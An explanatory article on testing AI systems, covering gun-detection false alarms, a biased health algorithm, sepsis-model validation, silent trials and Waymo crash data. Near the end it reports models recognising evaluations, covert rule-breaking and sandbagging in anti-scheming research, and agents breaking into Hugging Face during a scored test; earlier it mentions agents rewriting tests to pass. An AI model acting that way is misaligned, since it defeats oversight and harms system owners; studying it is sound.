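# Ethical and fair AI: does it work as intended, and how can severe failures be limited?

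## What does it mean for an AI system to work as intended?

Organisations use AI systems to decide, or help decide, who gets a welfare payment, a loan, a job interview, a place in a treatment programme or a visit from the police. AI ethics is the study of how such systems ought to treat people, and AI safety is the study of how they fail and how to keep the failures from hurting anyone. Both require finding out, before anyone trusts a system with these decisions, whether it does its job, how bad the results could be if it does not, and what would limit the harm. Engineers who build aircraft and medical devices have worked on the same questions for decades. These questions are harder to answer for AI because developers train most current systems on data instead of writing out the rules, so nobody can tell from the design how a system will behave in a new case.

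### A false alarm in Maryland

On the evening of October 20, 2025, sixteen-year-old Taki Allen was waiting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice, eating a bag of Doritos. The county's schools use Omnilert, software that searches security camera video for objects that look like guns. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the software sent an alert at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 two district safety officials and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23. The Baltimore Banner reported that week that police pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him, searched him and found only the bag.

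The company behind Omnilert told CNN, in a story KVIA carried, that "the process functioned as intended". The school district took the same position. Thirteen months later, Allen and three other students sued the company, the county, school officials and police officers. Griffith (2026), in *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*, quotes their allegation that officials deployed the system with "no standards or protocols" against false alerts.

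The company's statement is defensible. Its software is meant to flag possible guns for people to review. It did so, and within two minutes people made the right decision. Police still aimed guns at a boy because the software had flagged a snack as a possible gun. Whether the system worked therefore depends on whether "the system" means only the software or also includes the reviewers, the principal and the police. The boy could have been shot, since armed officers who expect a gunman sometimes shoot.

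Review by trained staff should have limited the harm, but it failed because of a problem with a text message. According to The Baltimore Banner, Maryland's inspector general for education found that a person who opened the alert on a phone and enlarged the picture could miss the message cancelling it. Fifteen people had received the alert, including the principal, though under the district's procedure principals got alerts for awareness only. Charles County, also in Maryland, sends Omnilert alerts only to its security team.

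### The basic terms

The *intended purpose* of a system is the use, users and conditions that its supplier or deployer states. Omnilert is intended to detect visible firearms on connected cameras, with trained people checking each alert. *Functionality* means whether a system does the job people use it for, regardless of whether that job is a good one. For example, a parent may object to cameras scanning children and still accept that the scanner finds guns.

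A *false positive* is a case that a system wrongly flags, and a *false negative* is a case that it wrongly fails to flag. Allen's snack was a false positive. Another lawsuit concerns an alleged false negative by the same product, Omnilert. In January 2025 a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot a classmate dead in the cafeteria, and Omnilert, which the district had bought and pupils had come to rely on, gave no warning.

 

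Musa reports in *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school* that Nashville's school board approved the contract in March 2023 and the software went live across the district in February 2024. The company told WPLN News that the system "did not malfunction in any way". The district had put the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras, and the only cafeteria camera running it pointed at a different part of the room. By that account, the software made no error because no gun was in the camera's view, but for the students in the cafeteria, the school's gun detection had still missed a gun.

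False positives and false negatives can be identified only once someone has defined what the system should find, and people define it differently. According to the Maryland lawsuit, more than 99 percent of alerts were false positives. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) traced that figure to the inspector general, who had found only that fewer than 1 percent of the alerts that reached the district called for a police response. Some of the others showed replica weapons or objects worth a second look. Charles County's security director says his district has had no false positives, but he also describes contacting parents about toy weapons, so he presumably counts a toy as a correct detection.

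The company's monitoring had already filtered out 96 percent of what the software flagged. Put together, the two figures imply that of every 10,000 objects the software picked out, about 400 reached the district and fewer than four needed police. Much of this follows from the *base rate*, the share of all cases that really have the property the system looks for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cameras see a million objects, of which ten are guns, and that a detector catches 99 percent of guns and wrongly flags one harmless object in a thousand. It will raise about ten true alarms and a thousand false ones. In general, if $b$ is the base rate, $s$ the share of real cases that the detector catches and $f$ the share of harmless cases that it flags, the share of alarms that are real is

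$$\frac{bs}{bs + (1-b)f}$$

which here comes to about 1 percent. A good detector of rare things will mostly raise false alarms, so a great deal hangs on what people do with each one.

A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. At Kenwood, the hazard was a cancelled alert that still looked active on the principal's phone. It would have harmed nobody if the principal had reached the security office first. *Severity* is how bad the harm from a failure is, not how likely it is. *Exposure* is how many people, decisions or assets a system can affect before someone stops it. The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras on Baltimore County's system, so a weakness in how alerts appear on a phone is present at all of its schools.

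### What people want, what they specify and what the system does

Parents and teachers want no child to be shot. A programmer cannot implement that goal directly, so the contract covers something narrower, such as detecting visible firearms on certain cameras and alerting certain staff. The finished product does something slightly different from what the contract describes. At Kenwood, it reacted to a hand held at an angle near the hip, with an object sticking out a little beyond the fingers.

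Engineers call checking a system against its specification *verification*, and checking it against the need the specification was meant to serve *validation*. If the company's account of Antioch is right, its software would pass verification there even though it did not meet the school's need. Two specialists told Musa in early 2025 that no data showed gun-detection software meeting the larger need of preventing school shootings, because the technology was too new. Good results before release can also be misleading, as Amsterdam found when it dropped a welfare-fraud model after a live pilot.

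The best-studied case of an AI system meeting its specification but not the need behind it comes from American health care. Health systems offer extra help to patients with complex conditions, and because places are limited, they use commercial software to rank who needs it most. Industry estimates suggest that tools of this kind score about 200 million Americans a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, using the records of 49,618 primary-care patients at an academic hospital, 6,079 of them Black, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients because the software predicted what a patient would cost. Black patients have less access to care, so less is spent on them than on equally sick White patients, and a low predicted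 cost did not mean good health.

The software met its specification. It predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out, so an engineer who compared the forecasts with the bills for each group would have found nothing wrong. More data or a better model would have made the cost forecasts more accurate without getting more help to the sick patients the software missed. Statisticians call this label bias. The training data contains a proxy for the quantity people care about, and for some groups the proxy diverges from that quantity. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* treats the algorithm as a well-known case. Obermeyer and colleagues could see the problem because they also had data on signs of uncontrolled illness. They calculated that removing the disparity would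 raise the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The result came from one hospital, and *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* repeats the researchers' caution that it might not hold at other sites. The manufacturer partly addressed this by running the analysis on a national data set of more than 3.5 million patients, and it confirmed the bias, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. The researchers and the company then tried a new target that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic conditions, and by one measure the bias fell by 86 percent.

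### Does it work at all?

The health algorithm became famous as a case of racial bias, but it also overlooked many of the sick people it was meant to find. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that this more basic kind of failure deserves attention first, and that scholars, journalists and policymakers tend to skip it. People debate whether a system is fair, explainable or open to misuse while taking for granted that it works, a habit the paper calls the functionality assumption.

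Raji and colleagues cite audits of hiring software as evidence. Auditors mostly check the four-fifths rule, under which the selection rate for a protected group should be at least 80 percent of the rate for the group with the highest rate. They rarely check whether the software can tell a good applicant from a bad one, so a tool that picked applicants at random would, on average, pass. Much fairness research likewise tries to balance fairness against accuracy, which assumes that the system has some accuracy to give up. Raji and colleagues also cite a survey of AI ethics guidelines, few of which mentioned that a product might not perform as advertised.

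The order of the questions matters. People may disagree for good reasons about whether a working product's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. A product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh, and consumer-protection law already covers the sale of products that fail to do what the seller promised. One victim described in the paper's opening pages is a father of two who went bankrupt after Michigan's unemployment system wrongly flagged him and over 20,000 others for fraud.

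It is hard to define what it means for an AI system to work. Raji and colleagues considered three definitions and found a problem with each. The first is fitness for the intended use, but some intended uses are impossible. The second is meeting the vendor's claims, but a vendor can choose specifications too weak for the problem. The third, meeting the expectations of everyone concerned, is too broad because it includes all of AI ethics. They therefore classified failures instead. From a register of over 800 AI incidents and controversies compiled by journalism professionals, they kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology was claimed to be AI or data-driven and the reported harm came from a failure of the technology itself. They tagged the cases, merged the tags over several rounds into four classes of failure, and illustrated these with known cases from the press and the research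 literature.

Impossible tasks are those that an AI system cannot do, however well it is engineered. In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced a paper on inferring criminality from a person's face "with no racial bias". Critics replied that the only plausible link between a person's face and a criminal record is bias in who gets a record. Raji and colleagues also include tasks that are impossible in practice because the necessary data do not exist. They put many predictive policing tools in this category because police records reflect where officers patrol and which victims come forward.

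In an engineering failure, the task is feasible but the builders make mistakes. In 2011, Idaho set out to calculate Medicaid assistance limits for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. When recipients reported sudden, drastic cuts, the state called its formula a trade secret until a court ordered its disclosure. The builders had thrown out two-thirds of their records because of entry errors and data that made no sense, then built the formula on the rest. The officials who heard appeals did not feel entitled to question the result, and Raji and colleagues count the lack of such a safeguard as an engineering failure too.

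Other systems fail only after release, when conditions change, when someone attacks them, or when people use them in ways the designers had not planned for. Police in Las Vegas used "non-suitable" photographs in almost half of their facial recognition searches in one year. This greatly raised the chance of a false match, though the software itself may have worked as well as when they bought it.

The remaining class, communication failures, covers false and misleading claims. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's face-matching service, Rekognition, on members of the US Congress at its default setting, and it wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon answered that police should set the confidence threshold at 95 or 99 percent. But it had promoted the service with thresholds of 80 or 85 percent and recommended higher ones only in manuals that users did not read.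 In a later case, reported by Musa, the district began installing weapon scanners from another company, Evolv, after the Nashville shooting. Evolv had already settled a federal lawsuit over "false claims", including the claim that its scanners could detect all weapons.

### How well the argument has held up

The 283 cases show many ways in which AI systems can fail, but not how often they fail, because a register of controversies does not count the systems that worked without incident. The paper's opening claim that deployed AI systems "often do not work" therefore needs other evidence.

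It is also hard to divide products cleanly into those that work and those that do not. Omnilert did detect the guns that police officers drew at Antioch after the shooting, and officials in Baltimore County say it has supplied information that helped prevent bad outcomes. When a detector finds some real guns but also raises many false alarms, people still have to weigh its benefits against its harms. The argument is strongest against products with no demonstrated benefit, and it is a good reason to demand evidence of benefit.

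One part of the argument made by Raji and colleagues has dated. In 2022 they called fears of losing control of a highly intelligent system "extremely premature", arguing that a system must work before it can work too well. AI has since become very capable, which removes some of the failures they describe. For example, IBM's cancer project at the MD Anderson hospital struggled to extract treatment timelines from doctors' fragmented notes, and current language models are far better at reading such text. But greater ability doesn't help a system identify criminals from their faces, because there is no real connection to find, and it doesn't correct Idaho's faulty records or exaggerated sales claims.

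It also introduces a failure that the four classes hardly cover, in which a capable system pursues something other than what people meant. For example, a coding agent asked to make a program pass its tests may rewrite the tests instead of fixing the program. The health algorithm was a milder, earlier example, because it performed well on a target that nobody would have chosen on reflection. Failures of ability and failures of aim call for different checks. Testing on realistic cases will usually reveal a lack of ability, but a capable system can pass every test of ability and still do the wrong thing, which makes validation more important than verification.

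### The European expert group's questions

Some ethics guidelines did not assume that AI systems work. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (Leslie, 2019), a guide for the British public sector, listed "unreliable, unsafe, or poor-quality outcomes" among the harms of AI, alongside discrimination and invasions of privacy. In April 2019, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, set up by the European Commission, published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, which named seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability.

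Whether a system works, how bad a failure could be and what limits the harm all fall under the guidelines' requirement for technical robustness and safety. In the European Commission's summary, systems must be accurate, reliable and reproducible, with a fallback plan "in case something goes wrong". The plan sets out what takes over, or what state the system enters, when it cannot do its job safely. PANELFIT's *Checklist*, from a European project on the ethics and law of data technologies, adapts the guidelines' pilot list of questions for developers. Under the checklist, developers should estimate the likely impact of a failure, set thresholds that trigger tested fallback plans, and work out how accuracy should be defined and how accurate the system must be for its use.

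The phrase about the definition of accuracy matters because the maker of the health software could have reported excellent accuracy, measured in dollars. Only someone who asked what the software was predicting accurately would have found the patients it passed over.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI presented its revised *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020) on 17 July 2020, after a pilot with more than 350 stakeholders (European Commission, *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, 2020). The revised list is a self-assessment tool that keeps the seven requirements and has headings for general safety, for accuracy, and for reliability and fallback plans. In the pilot version, quoted in *Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI*, the group had warned that completing the list was not evidence of legal compliance and that users would have to tailor it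 to each case. Binding duties came later, with the EU AI Act. Most of the difficulty lies in tailoring the list. Baltimore County, for example, could truthfully have answered that trained people reviewed every alert and could cancel it, without describing what a cancelled alert looked like on a principal's phone.

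## How can anyone tell whether it works?

Suppliers usually answer this question with a number, such as 95 percent accuracy. That number is of little use unless the buyer knows which cases the supplier tested, who chose them, and whether anyone acted on the results. Medicine has a well-developed routine for checking whether a system works. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of AI for choosing heart-rhythm drugs, sets out six stages: tests on old records, tests in other places and later years, a silent run on live patients, a small study with clinicians, a randomised trial, and surveillance after release. Much the same sequence suits a welfare or hiring system, starting with the developer's own benchmark. The later stages generally cost more, but they reveal failures that the earlier ones cannot.

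### Benchmarks, held-out data and new sites

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers. It is cheap to run and lets buyers compare products. But developers choose which results to publish, the answers may have leaked into the training data, and the problems may be very different from the buyer's own. For example, a gun detector's score on clear photographs of pistols is almost no help in predicting how well it will detect guns in dim footage from a school cafeteria.

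To test a system on held-out data, developers set aside part of their own data before training and run the trained system on it. A good result shows that the system has learned a pattern and has not just memorised its examples, but the pattern may still be the wrong one. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes software that was meant to tell bears from dogs but relied heavily on snow in the background. If the held-out photographs come from the same collection, they also show bears in snow, so the software passes.

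Testing at a new site, which researchers call external validation, removes that kind of help. The best-known example in medicine is a model for predicting sepsis.

### One alert in eight

Sepsis, a runaway response to infection that damages the organs, is a leading cause of death in American hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies hospitals with electronic records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. This is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

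In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model, using their own hospital's patients. About 7 percent of hospital stays involved sepsis. The model raised an alert for 33 percent of those stays (its *sensitivity*) and raised none for 83 percent of the others (its *specificity*). At those rates, 1,000 hospital stays would give the following counts.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
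|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 23 | 158 | 181 |
| No alert | 47 | 772 | 819 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Only 23 of the 181 alerts, or about one in eight, are right, and the base-rate formula given earlier yields the same share. Statisticians call this share the *positive predictive value*.

The table also shows why accuracy is a poor summary of the model's performance. The model is correct for 795 of 1,000 stays, so a salesperson could truthfully call it 80 percent accurate. But a program that never raised an alert would be 93 percent accurate, even though it would miss every case.

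Epic and the Michigan researchers disagreed partly because they measured different things. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers thought too imprecise to be useful to doctors or patients. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a model can score well by flagging patients the doctor has already identified.

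Michigan's result was fairly typical. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies covering 922,754 cases and found an AUROC of 0.65, well below Epic's range. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that individual validations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Epic's own figures may have been correct for the sites where it measured them.

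All of that concerns the first version. In 2022 Epic released a second, which addressed the earlier criticisms of its method and can be tuned by each hospital on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems that had switched to the new version. It beat the old one on every measure at every site, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. When the researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 percent for the original.

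The new version of the model is much better, but most of its alarms are still false. At Michigan, 13 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, about one in eight, as before, though it catches nearly twice the share of cases. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the best AUROC, but 20 percent of the patients flagged there had sepsis, compared with 26 percent at Oregon Health & Science University, where the AUROC was lower but sepsis was more than three times as common.

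A hospital could not safely have copied another's alert threshold either. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 on the model's 100-point scale, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. The model also cannot give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, and at Michigan 30 percent of sepsis cases met the definition within that hour and before any blood count had come back. Wong and colleagues excluded these patients from their test, as Epic recommends, but a hospital that relies on the model has to find them some other way. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version of the model.

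### Silent trials and pilots

In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases as they arrive, but the staff do not see its output. Researchers later compare its predictions with what happened. Nobody's care depends on the system, so a bad result does little harm.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent trial at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images of babies with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage, to predict which babies would need surgery, so that the others might be spared painful tests. On held-out data it had an AUROC of 0.90. From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran it on images from new clinic visits while the doctors treated the babies as usual. The AUROC fell to 0.50, and the model flagged every kidney at the threshold the team had chosen.

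The team first suspected that the cause was a difference in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and had a different mix of left and right kidney blockages. Adjusting for age and side barely helped. The main cause was the file format. The training images were JPEGs and many of the new ones were PNGs, and when the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to 0.85. Because the team had used these patients to find the fix, testing on them again would not have been fair. The team retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on new patients, where the AUROC was 0.91.

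A silent trial can also measure accuracy with less bias than a study of a system in use. Doctors who see a sepsis alert may order cultures and antibiotics, and researchers use those same orders to decide who had sepsis. An alert can therefore make a patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the new Epic model look more accurate than it was, although the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after hospitals switched to it. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts.

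A silent trial cannot show whether people do anything useful with the output. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that a silent run of software that reads tissue samples can reveal technical faults and slow responses, but cannot establish that pathologists will save any time. There is also no agreed way to run a silent trial, so how much one shows depends on how it was done. Researchers led by Adelaide University reviewed the practice worldwide in *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, and the university's announcement, *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), reports huge variation in how teams conduct these trials and what they measure.

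A limited pilot shows the system's output to real staff at a few sites. It can reveal that nurses dismiss the alerts unread, or that a form takes four minutes that staff don't have. Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model got as far as this stage. But pilots tend to make a system look better than it is, because the sites often volunteer and the developers are on hand to fix problems. Without a comparison group, it is also hard to tell whether an improvement came from the software or from the extra attention.

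### Randomised trials and monitoring in use

A randomised trial deals with the last problem by assigning the system to patients, caseworkers or offices at random. The groups are then alike on average in everything else, so a difference in results too large to be luck must come from the system and how people used it. *AI as an intervention* argues that developers of medical AI should plan backwards from this kind of test, because the purpose of a good prediction is to make patients healthier. A highly accurate sepsis model could save nobody if doctors had already spotted the same patients.

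*Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, by Han, Acosta and colleagues, reviewed 86 such trials and found that 70 reported a positive result on their main measure. That is encouraging, but it probably overstates the next product's chance of success, since disappointing trials often go unpublished. The main measure may also be something other than health, such as how many abnormalities a doctor detects.

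Most medical AI reaches the market without this evidence. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked up every AI device the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by December 5, 2025. They could link 34 of the 1,357 to registered trials, most of which measured diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for health. Three measured something that matters directly to patients, such as survival or serious illness. Much of this is because manufacturers usually get a device authorised by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which may never have had a trial itself.

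The true number of trials is probably higher. Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials through links in the agency's summary of each device, so they could have missed trials that began after the agency cleared it. Even if they missed many, most devices would still not have been tested for their effect on patients' health. That may be acceptable for many of them, such as software that sharpens a scan, but software that decides who gets treated first needs a mortality trial.

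Nearly three-quarters of the 34 randomised trials enrolled 500 people or fewer, too few to reveal a harm that affects one patient in 10,000. The results are also for the version of the system that the researchers tested, which the supplier may have replaced by the time they publish.

Monitoring a system in use covers far more cases than any trial, under real conditions, and can detect drift, the gradual loss of performance as the world changes. It comes last because people must be exposed to the system first. It is also weaker than a randomised trial at separating the system's effect from other changes at the same time. Monitoring misses some failures altogether. A hospital usually hears about a patient it should not have sent home, but an employer never learns how well the applicants rejected by its software would have done. At every stage, a good average can hide bad results for a smaller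 group.

### Failures too rare to test for

Suppose a system fails severely once in 10,000 uses. A team that tests it on 1,000 cases has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no such failure. If a government then uses the system on a million people, about 100 of them will suffer a severe failure.

Statisticians have a simple way of working out how much a clean record proves. If each trial has a probability $p$ of failure and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one for which that chance is 5 percent:

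$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the *rule of three*, 300 trials without a failure give 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one failure occurs.

Testers can find failures faster by looking for them, for example by giving the system the hardest cases they can think of. This is well worth doing, but it doesn't let them estimate how often the system will fail in practice, because nobody knows how often such cases will turn up.

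The rule also assumes that the trials resemble future use, and this assumption tends to fail first. A thousand near-identical cases are not a thousand independent trials. Updated software is, strictly speaking, a new system with no record. Conditions also vary between places and change over time. The National Academies describe models trained at a university hospital that do worse among military veterans or people in rural areas. This happens because training tends to sacrifice performance on rare cases for performance on common ones, and a case that is rare in one place may be common in another. After release, systems also encounter things that did not exist during testing, such as a new disease or a new kind of vehicle.

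Even extensive testing can greatly underestimate a system's failure rate if a small share of real use happens in conditions the tests didn't cover. Suppose three million trials without a failure have shown a failure rate below one in a million, but 1 percent of real use happens in untested conditions, where the system fails once in 1,000 times. The overall failure rate is then at least $0.01 \times 0.001$, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the limit the tests seemed to establish, and another million trials in the original conditions would not reveal the problem.

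Engineers can sometimes prove that traditional software meets its specification, instead of relying on tests alone. They mostly cannot do this for large neural networks, because nobody knows how to define mathematically what it means for a picture to contain a car, for example. They therefore have to rely on testing, so the calculations above apply.

### Driverless cars: enough miles to say something

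Few AI systems have been used enough to measure how often rare failures happen. Waymo's driverless taxis are an exception. In September 2026, Waymo published figures for about 270 million miles driven without a human driver (Waymo, 2026). Waymo calculates that, compared with human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, its cars were in 82 percent fewer crashes that injured anyone (841 fewer) and 95 percent fewer that caused serious injury or death (55 fewer).

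Those figures imply roughly 185 injury crashes, when human drivers would have had about 1,025, and about three serious crashes, when human drivers would have had 58. Waymo calculates its 95 percent confidence intervals by treating crashes as random counts. The same method gives a range of about 79 to 84 percent for the true reduction in injury crashes. The range for serious crashes is wider, about 85 to 99 percent, because the count is so small. These rough intervals allow only for chance in Waymo's own crashes, and errors in the estimate for human drivers would add to the uncertainty.

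For that estimate, Waymo bases its human benchmark on police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the areas where it operates, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It scales up the human figure for injury crashes because about a third of them go unreported. It makes no such correction for serious crashes, which if anything understates its advantage. Waymo could not match the time of day because it lacked data on when people drive. The benchmark also averages over all drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones. The comparison therefore estimates the effect of replacing a typical driver with a Waymo, and doesn't show whether a Waymo is as safe as a sober, attentive person in a new car.

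Waymo made that comparison itself, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a nonprofit research body, published one in July 2026. It covered 50 million driverless miles and 222 billion human ones (Claims Journal, *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds*, 2026) and used federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The institute counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers. They had 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries, which is close to Waymo's own figure.

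The results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. In Waymo's own figures through March 2026, San Francisco was among its best cities, with 90 percent fewer injury crashes. The two analyses do not contradict each other, because they count different crashes over different years and build their benchmarks differently. Anyone who quotes a single percentage for San Francisco should therefore say which crashes it counts.

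All this is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average drivers do on the streets where they have operated. It is weaker evidence about deaths. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so by the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive around 250 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is lower.

Waymo's past driving record is also weaker evidence about new places. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance, and Waymo notes that its cities had no significant snow. The company is now expanding to 15 American cities and more. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that its cars keep encountering situations they aren't prepared for. The old miles are still informative about braking, lane changes and pedestrians, but not about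 driving in snow.

### Average ability and a particular use

Researchers can test a sepsis model on its one task. A general-purpose AI model may both draft contracts and check benefits claims, and no supplier can test it on everything customers will ask it to do. Buyers therefore rely on broad measures of ability, and scores on these have risen very fast.

One of the more realistic tests is the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. A company's failed trial of an agent in 2025 is therefore very weak evidence of what agents can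 do now.

That company still can't tell from the new figure whether to use an agent. An agent that succeeds on 41 percent of projects might complete nearly all projects of one kind and hardly any of another, in which case a firm can hand over the kind it does well. Or it might succeed unpredictably on every kind, and then somebody has to check all its work.

An AI agent's success rate can vary widely between tasks. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. An engineer who judged the agents by the average would trust them too little to monitor training runs and far too much to write serving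 code.

An organization can check whether a model works by testing it on a sample of the cases it will actually handle, with the instructions and documents it will have in use. A benefits office could run 300 past claims through the model and have experienced staff mark the answers. If they found no serious errors, the office could use the rule of three to estimate that the rate of serious errors is below about 1 percent for claims like those. At 100,000 claims a year, that could still mean up to 1,000 serious errors, so the office might reasonably want a larger sample. It would also have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model.

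### When a model can recognise a test

All of these methods assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as it does in use. This is a reasonably safe assumption for a sepsis model, which applies the same formula wherever its inputs come from. Language models, however, can detect signs that they are being tested, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. A test question may be unusually tidy or involve a fictional company with an implausibly convenient secret, and models are trained on a great deal of text about how people test AI. Evaluation awareness becomes a problem when the model then behaves differently. Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleaner during emissions tests because engineers had programmed them to, but a language model can learn similar behavior in training without anyone intending it.

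In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked which came from tests and which from real use. The best of these models, all now well over a year old, scored an AUROC of 0.83, not far below people's 0.92.

A test can make a model look safer than it is if the model behaves better when it recognises the test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem in OpenAI models that the researchers had trained not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test. After training, one model's rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent, but the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. When the researchers varied how aware the models were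 of being tested, raising that awareness reduced covert actions and lowering it increased them. The researchers could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests, in which case it would not carry over fully to real use.

AI systems that know they are being tested do not always behave better. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR investigated and concluded in August 2026 that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation was scored. Their conduct was alarming, but it is hard to say how much it reveals about agents doing ordinary, unscored work.

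When a model knows it is being tested, this weakens evidence about its conduct more than evidence about its ability. A model that solves a hard problem in a test has shown that it can, though one that fails might be failing on purpose. Good conduct is harder to interpret, because a model that behaves well only when watched gives the same result as one that always behaves well.

Testers can tell the two apart more easily if they use real cases instead of invented ones. In a silent trial, the model receives the same live inputs as in actual use, and those inputs contain few signs that nobody will act on its answers. This works for a model that only gives advice, but an agent that sends emails and moves money can't run silently in the same way, because its later steps depend on what its earlier ones did. Testers have to build a simulated environment for it, and a capable agent may detect the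 simulation.

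## Does it work equally well for everyone it affects?

A system's average error rate mostly reflects its errors on the largest group. Suppose a program gets 5 percent of cases wrong in a group that makes up nine-tenths of applicants, and 25 percent wrong among the rest. Its overall error rate is 7 percent. A buyer who sees only that figure won't learn that members of the smaller group face five times the risk of an error.

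*Group fairness* concerns how a system's errors, and the burdens they cause, fall on different groups. It is only one kind of fairness, since a welfare office could spread its mistakes evenly and still treat everyone harshly. But researchers can measure it, and the city of Amsterdam worked hard to achieve it. Amsterdam's attempt is also unusually well documented. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there are few independent evaluations of the systems governments use in welfare and employment.

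### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and can send a suspicious one to the city's investigators. The investigators can request bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced. The applicant may wait longer for money as a result. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to city figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

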